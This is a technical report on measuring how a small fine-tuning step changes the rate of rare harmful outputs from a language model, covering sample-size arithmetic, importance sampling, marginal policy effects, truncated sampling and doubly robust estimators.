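# Measuring how a small fine-tuning step changes the probability of rare harmful outputs: what doubly robust estimators can and cannot do

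## Small updates and rare harmful outputs: the measurement problem

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that can already write, such as the one behind a chatbot. A developer shows the model new examples or rewards some of its answers, and slightly adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The aim may be a new skill, a different tone, or firmer refusals of dangerous requests. The same adjustment can also have unintended effects, including changing how often the model produces something harmful. If harmful outputs are common, developers can easily measure the change by sampling answers before and after fine-tuning and counting the harmful ones. If they occur once in a hundred thousand answers, or once in a million, counting requires a very large number of samples, and detecting a small change in the probability requires far more than estimating the probability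 itself.

Statisticians use doubly robust estimators for a similar problem in causal inference, predicting what would happen if a decision rule changed slightly, using data collected under the old rule. These estimators combine a prediction of the outcome with a weighted correction for the prediction's errors. Their estimate of the difference between the two rules should have low variance when the change is small, because noise in the outcome affects it only in proportion to how far the rules differ. No published study appears to have used them to measure how a fine-tuning step changes rare harms, so any assessment has to rely on their theory and on related experiments.

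### The model as a policy

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the output tokens so far (together, the prefix). The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. The probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over outputs y for each prompt x. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π(y | x).

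A setting called temperature controls how the software draws each token. At temperature 1, it picks each token with the probability the model assigned. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one, so a given prompt always yields the same output. A tiny change in the weights shifts every probability smoothly at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it either leaves the output unchanged or replaces it with another. The rest of this report assumes temperature 1 unless a study used a different setting.

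A fine-tuning step turns π into a new policy π′. The step may be a single weight update or a short training run. We call it small if π′ assigns nearly the same probabilities as π to most outputs.

The harm indicator h(x, y) equals 1 if output y counts as harmful for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The harm probability p is the chance that a response from π is harmful. With D(x) for the share of traffic that prompt x makes up,

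$$p=\sum_x D(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,h(x,y).$$

Replacing π with π′ gives p′, and the quantity to measure is p′ − p. The prompts D and the indicator h stay fixed, so any difference comes from the change in the model.

In practice, the value of h is assigned by a judge, which is a classifier or another language model and makes errors. The judge also needs a threshold for what counts as harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scores outputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A lower threshold would have given a larger p for the same model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, the prompts, the scoring rule and the sampling protocol, and that changing any of the last three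 changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

### What one in a million amounts to

Suppose p is one in a million. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If each received one response a week, 1,200 responses a week would be harmful. Real traffic is much heavier. In mid-2025, ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent it over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If messages per user have held steady since, users now send around 4.3 billion a day, and about 4,300 responses a day would be harmful.

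These are averages, which are easy to confuse with the chance of at least one harmful output. A model that answers a million queries a day at this rate produces one harmful output a day on average. Angell and colleagues make this calculation in a footnote and treat the result as the chance of at least one, but that chance is only about 63%, because some days have none and others have two or three. With billions of messages, the distinction no longer matters because at least one harmful output is almost certain.

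How bad 4,300 responses are depends on what h counts. Rude replies at that rate would be a nuisance, but usable instructions for a weapon would be serious enough that a developer would want to know if the rate rose or fell by 20%.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

Two models can have the same harm probability, p, of one in 100,000 but distribute the risk differently across prompts. In one model, every prompt has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output. In the other, one prompt in 100,000 always produces a harmful output and the rest never do. p is the same in both cases because it averages over both prompts and outputs.

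A tester has to distinguish rare outputs from rare prompts, because they call for different searches. If ordinary prompts occasionally yield harm, the tester can sample one of them repeatedly. If only rare prompts yield harm, the tester has to search across prompts, since repeatedly sampling the wrong one will find nothing.

Angell and colleagues fix a prompt and estimate the chance of a harmful response to it. They had found that 10,000 samples per prompt exposed harmful answers to many requests where a single answer had looked safe. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead studied outputs that are rare only because the prompts that produce them are rare. They ran small models at temperature 0, so that each prompt had one fixed continuation, and looked at events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand.

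Deployed systems combine risk concentrated in a few prompts with risk spread thinly across many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives every prompt its own probability of eliciting a behaviour, observes that much of the risk often sits in the few prompts where it is largest, and forecasts those extremes from smaller test sets. But most traffic is mundane. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations, and a tiny risk in each request like these is multiplied by a very large number of requests.

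### Sampling and reweighting

To estimate p by plain sampling, we draw n responses from π, have the judge label them, and report the harmful fraction. This estimate is right on average, and its standard error, the typical size of its error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is well below 1/n, the sample almost always contains no harmful output, so the estimate is zero. As Wu and Hilton point out, we cannot tell from an estimate of zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

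Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, encountered this problem with a real fine-tune. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to compare two secret tokens in constant time. The failure was a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples from each version typically showed no failures. Zero in 2,000 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any rate up to about 150 per 100,000, so they could not tell whether the fine-tune had achieved its purpose of making the failure rarer. Settling the question by counting took a few hundred thousand samples.

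Even large tests do little to distinguish between very low rates of harmful output. Kaur calculates that 100,000 trials without a harmful output shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000.

Importance sampling gets around the shortage by sampling from a different distribution and correcting for the switch. The correction uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an output under one policy divided by its probability under another. Take a single prompt with only three possible outputs:

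| Output | h | π | π′ | π′/π | Proposal g | π/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0.900 | 0.8900 | 0.989 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Harmless answer | 0 | 0.099 | 0.1088 | 1.099 | 0.20 | 0.495 |
| Harmful answer | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

Ten thousand samples from π contain about 10 harmful answers, give or take 3, so they estimate p as 0.001 with an error of roughly a third. We could instead sample from a proposal, a different distribution whose samples we reweight to estimate p. If the proposal is g, a hypothetical model that gives harmful answers half the time, ten thousand samples contain about 5,000 harmful answers, give or take 50. Each is 500 times as common under g as under π, so each gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. The weighted total is 10, which again gives p = 0.001, but with an error of about 1%.

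This works for any proposal g because the weights cancel the change of distribution exactly:

$$\sum_y g(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(y\mid x)}\,h(x,y)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,h(x,y).$$

The only requirement is that g gives nonzero probability to every harmful output that π can produce. Language models sampled at temperature 1 normally meet this requirement because they give every token nonzero probability. Software that removes unlikely tokens before sampling can violate it.

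The old policy π can serve as the proposal. If we weight each of the 10 harmful answers sampled from π by the ratio π′/π = 1.2, the total is 12 in 10,000, which is the correct p′. This requires no samples from π′.

The toy example is easier than a real case in two ways. First, it has exactly one harmful answer, so every harmful sample gets the same weight. A real model can express a harmful idea in many different texts, and a fine-tuning step may make some of them more likely and others less likely. Second, its harm probability is relatively high, at one in a thousand. If it were one in a hundred thousand, 10,000 samples from π would contain no harmful output about nine times in ten, and the estimate would then be zero even with a weight of 1.2 on harmful samples.

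### The price of a naive comparison

Without reweighting, a developer who wants to know whether a fine-tuning step raised the probability of harmful outputs has to sample both versions separately and compare the counts. Across 4.3 billion daily messages, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 100,000 would mean about 8,600 more harmful responses a day.

If each version supplies n responses, the difference between the two harmful fractions has a standard error of about √(2μ(1 − μ)/n), where μ is the average of the two probabilities. The usual test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (its "power"), the true gap δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

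$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\delta^2}.$$

*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses this formula to calculate that detecting a difference of five percentage points between success rates near one half takes about 1,600 samples on each side. With μ = 0.000011 and δ = 0.000002, the formula gives about 43 million responses from each version.

Those 43 million would contain about 431 harmful outputs before the step and 517 after it. The gap is 86, and chance alone typically moves it by about 31 either way. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% would take roughly the same number of harmful outputs, but 43,000 responses per version would supply them. Rarity mainly increases the number of harmless responses that someone has to generate and label along the way.

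Smaller steps require more responses, because the formula divides by δ². If a more cautious step raises the rate only from 1.0 to 1.1 per 100,000, the developer needs about 165 million responses per version. This makes it hard to monitor training closely, because dividing the run into smaller steps makes the change at each step harder to detect.

All of this assumes a perfect judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand. False alarms then outnumber true harms by about a hundred to one, and the required sample rises to about 4 billion responses per version, even if the false-alarm rate is the same before and after the step. If the fine-tune changes the model's style enough to shift that rate by two in a million, the result would look just like the effect under study. The actual false-alarm rate may well be higher than one in a thousand. *Are LLM Safety Judges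 Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives about 5% as a typical "jitter" rate, the background instability of verdicts, for Claude or Gemini as judge. Jitter differs from a false-alarm rate and probably affects mostly borderline cases, but it is thousands of times larger than the probabilities being measured.

The formula for n does not depend on how π and π′ are related, so it would give the same 43 million for two models built by different companies on different data. But a developer who has just taken a small fine-tuning step has both versions, and can run both over any text that either one produces to compute exactly how much more or less likely the step has made it. The naive comparison does not use this information. Can reweighting one version's samples by these known changes in probability do better?

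## The marginal effect of a policy change

Reweighting outputs from π by the likelihood ratio π′(y | x)/π(y | x) is difficult when the outputs are long. The ratio for a 500-token response is the product of 500 token ratios, so small differences compound. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 145 times as likely. When weights vary this much between responses, the estimate is noisy.

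One way around this is to measure only the marginal effect, which is the rate at which the harm probability changes as the policy starts to move from π towards π′. Multiplying this rate by the size of the step approximates p′ − p. The approximation is good only if the rate barely changes over the step.

### Marginal effects in economics and medicine

Economists became interested in marginal effects because real policies rarely change what everyone does. A tuition subsidy persuades some additional school leavers to go to college, and their benefit may differ greatly from the population average. *Evaluating Marginal Policy Changes and the Average Effect of Treatment* (Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil, 2010) shows that the effects of marginal policy changes are easier to estimate than conventional treatment effects, and that they depend on the direction of the change. *Marginal Interventional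 Effects* (Zhou and Opacic, 2022) gives the example of a subsidy for all students and one for poorer students only. Both send more people to college, but they send different people, so the benefit per extra student can differ. The effect of a fine-tuning step can also depend on its direction. A step that makes a model more polite and an equally small step that makes it more compliant may have very different effects on p.

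In medicine, the motivation was a shortage of data. To compare treating everyone with treating no one, a statistician needs every kind of patient to have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, but many patients are certain to be treated or certain not to be. In *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, Kennedy (2017) proposed instead multiplying each patient's odds of treatment by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.5, a 25% chance becomes 33% and a 5% chance becomes 7.3%. A chance of zero stays at zero, so the statistician doesn't have to guess how treatment would affect patients who never receive it.

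Kennedy also considered sequences of decisions. If a coin flip decides whether to treat a patient at each of ten points, there are 1,024 possible treatment histories, and a trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have a 99% chance of including every one. A 500-token response has vastly more possible histories, too many for any sample to cover.

McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional incremental effects*, defined an effect for an infinitesimal shift as the derivative of the outcome as the odds of treatment change. They applied their methods to intensive care and estimated that mild changes in admission rates would barely affect mortality, while greatly increasing the odds of admission would raise it. They also warned that an effect can be easy to estimate without being relevant to the question. This applies to fine-tuning too, where the developer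 wants to know p′ − p and uses the derivative only to approximate it.

### The infinitesimal policy effect

Lai and Wager (2026), in *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness*, extended marginal effects to sequences of decisions in which each decision can alter the circumstances of the next. One of their examples is a shop whose customers judge today's price against the prices they remember. At each step t, the policy looks at the history so far, Sₜ, and draws an action Aₜ, and an outcome Yₜ follows. Lai and Wager consider a path of policies π_ε that starts at π when ε = 0, and define the infinitesimal policy effect as

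$$\Theta=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}Y_t\right]_{\varepsilon=0}.$$

Here 𝔼_ε is the average when π_ε makes all the decisions, T is the number of steps, and γ is a discount factor that can give later outcomes less weight.

Text generation fits this framework. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a decision process in which the history is the prefix, the action is the next token, and a single reward is given when the text is complete. If we use the harm indicator h as the reward, without discounting, Θ is the derivative of the harm probability.

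Lai and Wager assume that, given the recorded history, the choice of action has no hidden connection with later outcomes. This holds by construction for a language model, because its software draws each token using probabilities that depend only on the prefix. The assumption is often doubtful in other settings. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment based on something about the patient that never reaches the medical record.

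To compute Θ we need the score weight H, the relative rate at which a token's probability changes along the path:

$$H_t(s,a)=\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}\left.\frac{d\,\pi_\varepsilon(a\mid s)}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}.$$

If a token has H = 0.2, its probability initially grows at a rate of 20% per unit of ε. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one, so their increases and decreases cancel, and H averages to zero over tokens drawn from π.

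### Swapping one token at a time

Lai and Wager give several examples of paths. The one that suits text is the action swap. Whenever π has drawn a token, the software discards it with a small probability ε and draws a replacement from π′. It then carries on from whichever token it has kept. Token a now has probability (1 − ε)π(a | s) + επ′(a | s) after prefix s, which changes at the rate π′ − π. Dividing by π gives

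$$H_t(s,a)=\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1.$$

A developer with both versions of a model can calculate H directly, whereas in most applications of the method statisticians have to estimate it from data.

The other ingredient is q(s, a), the chance that the output will be harmful if token a follows prefix s and π writes the rest. Lai and Wager's Theorem 2 expresses Θ in two ways. For token swaps they are

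$$\Theta=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[h\sum_t H_t(S_t,A_t)\right]\qquad\text{(forward)}$$

$$\Theta=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\Big(\sum_a \pi'(a\mid S_t)\,q(S_t,a)-q(S_t,A_t)\Big)\right]\qquad\text{(backward)}.$$

The forward form takes complete outputs from π and adds up the score weights of the harmful ones. The backward form computes, for each token in each output, how much the chance of harm would change on average if a draw from π′ replaced that token.

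Suppose a prompt has one harmful output, which is two tokens long. The old policy π produces the first token with probability 0.001 and then the second with probability 0.01, so the harm probability p is 1 in 100,000. A fine-tuning step doubles both token probabilities, so each token's weight H is 1. In the forward form, Θ is p times the sum of the two weights, or 2 per 100,000.

The backward form gives the same answer. At the first position, π′ raises the probability of the dangerous token by 0.001, and π then completes the harm with probability 0.01, which adds 1 per 100,000. Generation reaches the dangerous second position with probability 0.001, and there π′ raises the probability of completing the harm by 0.01, which adds another 1 per 100,000.

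The two forms behave differently when harm is rare. If a sample contains no harmful output, every term in the forward form is zero and so is the estimate. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes the same problem in a chain of 50 states, where an agent acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach its goal. Until the agent gets there, any sensible estimate of the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the policy) is zero. As the paper notes, zero is a quite accurate estimate of the gradient's size, which is tiny, but gives no information about its direction. A developer therefore can't tell from such an estimate whether the fine-tuning step made the model safer or more dangerous.

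The backward form can give a nonzero estimate even when no sample is harmful, because it uses q instead of observed harm. But it needs a q that is accurate for very small probabilities. The doubly robust estimator combines the two forms, so that each can correct errors in the other.

When the step makes the first dangerous token twice as likely, the model reaches the second position twice as often, but neither form has a term for this. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the derivative needs no such term. Lai and Wager's theorem generalises this result, which is known as the policy-gradient theorem. The term is unnecessary because q for the first token already includes everything that may follow under π. The extra visits to the second position would need a separate term only if the policy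 had also changed there, and the extra effect of making both changes at once is too small to appear in a derivative, though it can be large in a step of finite size.

### What the derivative leaves out

After the step, the two-token output has probability 0.002 × 0.02, or 4 per 100,000. The true change is 3 per 100,000, while the derivative gives 2. The missing 1 comes from outputs that depend on both changes, where π′ picks both tokens and π would have picked neither.

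The same thing happens with longer outputs. Each token ratio is 1 + H, so the likelihood ratio of a whole output is

$$\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\prod_t(1+H_t)=1+\sum_t H_t+\sum_{s<t}H_sH_t+\cdots$$

If we multiply both sides by h and average over outputs from π, the left side becomes p′, the 1 on the right becomes p, and the sum of single weights becomes Θ. The remaining terms, called cross terms, are products of two or more weights and are not included in the marginal effect.

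When both probabilities double, the single weights contribute 1 + 1 and the cross term contributes 1. If both rise tenfold instead, each H is 9, so the single weights contribute 18 and the cross term 81. The true change is then 99 per 100,000, and the derivative omits more than four fifths of it.

Researchers who train language models rely on the same approximation. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, use it to explain why training can work when it rewards whole responses but weights each token separately. They argue that dropping the cross terms has little effect as long as the policy being trained stays close to the one that generated the responses. They also point out that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model often compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. If a developer takes π from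 one program and π′ from the other, some of the apparent change will be numerical error, and for a very small step, most of the change could be.

"Close" has to refer to the whole output. Take a harmful response of 500 tokens, each of which becomes more likely by the same percentage:

| Rise per token | True rise for the response | Rise from single weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 65% | 50% |
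| 1% | about 14,400% | 500% |

The approximation fails completely even when the change is only 1% per token. Real steps raise the probability of some tokens and lower that of others, so their effects partly cancel. They cancel less if the step specifically favours the kind of text that counts as harmful.

Several papers put a limit on the error. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), the limit on the error in a training gradient grows with e^D − 1, where D adds up the absolute logarithms of all the token ratios in the response. It is small only when this total is small. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, give a limit that applies directly to the expected outcome. For harm, it is

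$$\big|\,p'-(p+\Theta)\,\big|\le 2A\Big(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\Big)^2,$$

where εₜ is the largest share of probability that the step moves at position t, over all possible prefixes, and A is the most that any one token can raise or lower the chance of harm.

This limit is too loose to be much use for rare harms. In the example with doubled probabilities, the step moves 0.001 of the probability at the first position and 0.01 at the second, and A is nearly 1. The limit is then 24 per 100,000, while the actual error is 1 per 100,000. For 500-token responses, guaranteeing an error below 2 per million (the size of a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 100,000) would require the step to move at most about 0.0002% of the probability at an average position. Few useful fine-tuning steps are likely to be that small. The formula covers the worst case, in which all the probability that moves goes towards harm, and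 it does not tighten when p is small.

### Three paths to the same model

The derivative also depends on how the path gets from π to π′. There are at least three natural choices.

The simplest way to mix the two models is to pick one at random before each response and have it write the whole output, choosing π′ with probability ε. The harm probability is then (1 − ε)p + εp′, which is linear in ε, so its derivative is exactly p′ − p. This is the full difference between the two models, but it is no easier to estimate in this form. The entire output now counts as a single action, whose score weight is the full likelihood ratio minus one. That ratio is the product of 500 token ratios, with all its variance, so the method amounts to ordinary importance sampling.

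Mixing token by token is the swap described above. Kakade and Langford studied this path in general and showed that the derivative depends on how much better or worse the new policy's actions are in the situations that the old policy reaches. Multiplying the derivative at zero by ε gives a linear estimate of the change, and the error in this linear estimate is proportional to ε² when ε is small. In the doubling example, the harm probability along the path is (1 + ε)² per 100,000. At ε = 0.1, it has risen by 0.21 per 100,000, and the linear estimate is 0.20. At ε = 1, the end of the path at π′, the true rise is 3 and the estimate is 2. The estimate is too low because the curve gets steeper as ε grows, while the derivative at zero reflects only the initial slope.

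The third path, used in the policy-gradient theorem, moves the model's weights in a straight line from their old values to their new ones. It is the closest of the paths to what training does. H then comes from the gradient of each token's log-probability, multiplied by the change in the weights. How well this works depends on how the network responds. A simple case for comparison with the other paths is an update that moves the model's logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities, in a straight line. H is then the logarithm of the token ratio plus a correction, which is small in this example. A doubling gives an H of about 0.7 instead of 1, and a tenfold rise gives about 2.3 instead of 9.

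When there are two options, Kennedy's intervention follows this kind of path, because multiplying the odds by a factor adds a constant to the log odds. *Interpolated Stochastic Interventions Based on Propensity Scores, Target Policies and Treatment-Specific Costs* (de Aguas, 2025) extends the intervention to several options, with paths from the current policy towards a blend of that policy and a chosen target.

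For the two-token harm, the paths give these changes per 100,000 responses:

| | Both probabilities double | Both rise tenfold | Both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | +3 | +99 | −0.75 |
| Mixing whole outputs | +3 | +99 | −0.75 |
| Mixing token by token | +2 | +18 | −1 |
| Moving the logits | +1.4 | +4.7 | −1.4 |

Token mixing is more accurate than moving the logits because it uses the exact ratio for each token and omits only the cross terms. A developer with both models can also compute it more easily, since it needs two probabilities per token and no gradients.

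In the last column, both derivatives exaggerate the improvement, just as they understate the increases in the other columns. The harm probability was only 1 per 100,000 to begin with, so a fall of 1 would eliminate the harm and a fall of 1.4 would make its probability negative. If the step raises the probability of every token in a harmful output, or lowers the probability of every token, the product of the ratios is at least as large as one plus the sum of the weights, so any error in the approximation makes the step look safer than it is. When some tokens become more likely and others less likely, the error can go either way.

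### Tokens that the old policy never produces

All of this relies on samples from π, so a token that π never produces cannot contribute, and computing its score weight would require dividing by zero. Lai and Wager therefore require first-order support, which means that if π gives an action zero probability, that probability must also have a zero rate of change at the start of the path.

This is weaker than the usual requirement, which rules out new actions altogether. Suppose a shop has always kept its prices within a fixed range, and an intervention adds a little random noise to them, so that a few fall outside the range. If the chance of this shrinks faster than ε, for example in proportion to ε², those prices contribute nothing to the derivative, and data on the old prices are enough to estimate it. Lai and Wager credit Carneiro and colleagues with this insight for single decisions.

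The weaker condition does not help with token swaps. A token that only π′ can produce appears with probability επ′, which is proportional to ε, so its rate of change is not zero. Every token that π′ can produce must therefore have nonzero probability under π.

Removing unlikely tokens before sampling can break this condition. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, as *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines it, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (a threshold, unrelated to the harm probability). Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

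Suppose a model uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, and four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The first two add up to 0.96, so the software removes the others. A fine-tuning step then changes the probabilities to 0.88, 0.06, 0.045 and 0.015. The first two now add up to only 0.94, so the software also keeps the third token, which leads to harm. The model's own probability for that token rose only from 3% to 4.5%, but after rescaling, the probability that users receive it rose from zero to 4.6%, or about one response in 22. No number of samples from the old truncated policy could have revealed this, because none would contain the token. Changing the weights gradually would not prevent the jump, which happens as soon as the first two probabilities add up to less than 0.95.

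Truncation causes a similar problem in training when the software samples from a truncated distribution but the trainer calculates with the full one. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes, and found 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled, seven of which trained with an uncorrected mismatch between the two distributions. In the paper's experiments, the mismatch made the model's choices drift towards more or less randomness. Importance ratios did not repair this drift, 98% of which remained after one update.

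*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. The first is for the trainer to record which tokens the software kept at each position and apply the same restriction to the new policy. This avoids division by zero, but it is a problem for measuring harm because it also excludes the tokens that have just become available. The second is to turn off truncation while sampling, as the paper's experiments did.

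A developer whose product truncates its outputs could use the second remedy and still measure the harm that users see. The developer would sample from the full version of π as a proposal, then reweight the samples to match the truncated versions of π and π′. In the example above, about 3% of the samples would contain the third token at that position. These samples would get a weight of zero under the old truncated policy and a positive weight under the new one, so the estimate would include the new harm.

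## The doubly robust estimator and its two safeguards

The forward form of Lai and Wager's theorem gives a wrong answer if the score weights H are wrong, and the backward form gives a wrong answer if q, the chance of harm after each token, is wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both H and q, and it is right on average if either of them is right.

Statisticians first developed doubly robust estimation for missing data, such as the answers of people who never respond to a survey. One remedy is to predict the missing answers from details such as age and income. Another is to give extra weight to respondents who resemble the people who did not answer. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) points out that survey statisticians were already combining the two in the 1970s, and that James Robins and his colleagues developed related methods for incomplete data in the 1990s. *Doubly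 Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) used the combination to evaluate a new policy from records of an old one.

### Three estimates of the same change

Suppose a fine-tuning step changes only the first word of a model's response to a borderline request, and that this word determines whether the model answers or refuses. The old policy π answers 20% of the time, and the new policy π′ answers 25% of the time. Under both policies, one answer in ten is harmful and refusals are never harmful. On average, 10,000 responses from π contain 2,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful, and 10,000 from π′ contain 2,500 answers, of which 250 are harmful. The true change is +50 harmful responses per 10,000. With only one decision there are no cross terms, so the marginal effect for token swaps exactly equals this change.

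The direct estimate relies on an outcome model, whose prediction q̂ is an estimate of q, the true chance of harm. The new policy gives 500 more answers, and if q̂ is 0.10 for each, the estimate is 500 × 0.10 = 50. If the outcome model wrongly puts the chance of harm at 0.06, the estimate is 30. Sampling more answers will not correct this error unless the developer uses them to improve the outcome model.

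The weighted estimate uses observed harm instead. The new policy is 1.25 times as likely to answer as the old one, so each answer has a score weight of 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and the 200 harmful answers give an estimate of 200 × 0.25 = 50. If the developer's records wrongly listed π's answering rate as one in six, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 and the weight 0.5, so the estimate would be 100.

To get the doubly robust estimate, we subtract the predicted number of harmful outputs from the observed number, multiply the difference by the weight, and add the result to the direct estimate. With q̂ at 0.06, the outcome model predicts 120 harmful outputs among the 2,000 answers, but there are 200. Multiplying the difference of 80 by the correct weight of 0.25 gives a correction of 20, which raises the direct estimate from 30 to 50. If the outcome model is right, the predicted and observed numbers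 match on average, so the correction averages zero even if the weight is wrong.

| | q̂ (truth 0.10) | Weight (truth 0.25) | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.06 | 0.25 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Weight wrong | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 0.06 | 0.50 | 30 | 100 | 70 |

Dudík and colleagues tested the second row's situation on real data. They took nine public classification datasets, had a random rule pick one class per item, and let the estimators use only whether that pick was correct. They knew the random rule's probabilities exactly, but their simple linear outcome model fitted badly. They compared the estimators by root mean squared error, the typical size of an estimate's error, including both bias and random noise. On their largest dataset, with 20,000 items in 26 classes, this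 error was 0.213 for the direct estimate, 0.049 for the weighted estimate and 0.030 for the doubly robust one. On several other datasets, the weighted and doubly robust estimates were about equally good.

### When both ingredients are wrong

In the table's last row, the doubly robust estimate is 20 too high. Lai and Wager give a formula for this error, which they call the mixed-bias identity. With Ĥ for the weight that the estimator uses, and no discounting, it is

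$$\text{bias}=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[(H_t-\hat H_t)(\hat q_t-q_t)\Big].$$

Each term is the error in the weight times the error in the outcome model, so the bias is zero if either error is zero. In the example, the weight is off by 0.25 and the outcome model by 0.04, so their product is 0.01. Only the 20% of responses that are answers contribute, so the bias is 0.002, or 20 per 10,000.

The errors in the weight and the outcome model multiply, so if each is off by 10% in the example, the estimate is off by only 1%. Rotnitzky, Smucler and Robins (2019), in *Characterization of parameters with a mixed bias property*, describe a large class of quantities that have estimators whose errors multiply in this way. They show that one ingredient can be very complex, and therefore slow to learn from data, as long as the other is simple enough to learn quickly.

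Large errors can make the doubly robust estimate worse than the simpler ones. In the example, it is better than the direct estimate only if the weight is off by less than 100%. In the last row the weight is off by exactly 100%, and the two estimates tie, with one 20 too low and the other 20 too high. If the weight were 0.75, the doubly robust estimate would be 90, twice as far from the truth as the direct estimate. Likewise, if the outcome model's prediction is off by more than 100%, the weighted estimate has less bias than the doubly robust one. Outcome models for common events are rarely that far off, but a model for a rare harm could easily predict ten in a million when the truth is one in a million, an error of 900%.

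Kang and Schafer simulated what happens when both ingredients are moderately wrong. The outputs of the wrong models had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models, and standard checks gave little reason for concern. Yet none of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than simply predicting the missing values. They concluded that, at least in some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one." *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* found a similar failure in only one of its two simulation studies. In that study, only the estimator that adds a weighted correction, like the one described here, did much worse than the methods that use only one ingredient.

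A developer who holds both versions of a language model is in a better position, because they can compute the weights directly from the two models' token probabilities. If those probabilities are exact, every term in the mixed-bias identity is zero, whatever the outcome model predicts. Even if it predicts zero harm everywhere, the doubly robust estimate just equals the weighted estimate. In fine-tuning, then, the outcome model serves only to reduce noise when the weights are exact. It becomes a safeguard against bias again if the weights are slightly wrong, for example because the sampling and training software compute different probabilities.

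The outcome model may reduce the noise only a little. In the example, the number of harmful answers in 10,000 responses is 200, give or take 14. The weighted estimate multiplies this count by 0.25, so its standard error is 3.5 per 10,000. The doubly robust estimate's standard error is 3.4, even with a perfect outcome model and the direct part calculated from the known probabilities. The outcome model can predict that a tenth of the answers will be harmful, but it cannot predict which ones from the first word. In Dudík and colleagues' variance formula, this remaining randomness adds equally to the variance of the weighted and doubly robust estimates. When they used both methods to estimate average visits to a web portal, the doubly robust estimate's error was 13.6% smaller on average.

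### A correction at every token

For longer responses, Lai and Wager make the same correction at every step. With token swaps and n responses sampled from π, their estimator is

$$\hat\Theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t\Big[\underbrace{\sum_a \pi'(a\mid S_t)\,\hat q(S_t,a)-\hat q(S_t,A_t)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\hat H_t(S_t,A_t)\big(h-\hat q(S_t,A_t)\big)}_{\text{correction}}\Big],$$

where h, Sₜ and Aₜ belong to response i. Setting Ĥ to zero gives the direct estimate, and setting q̂ to zero gives the weighted one.

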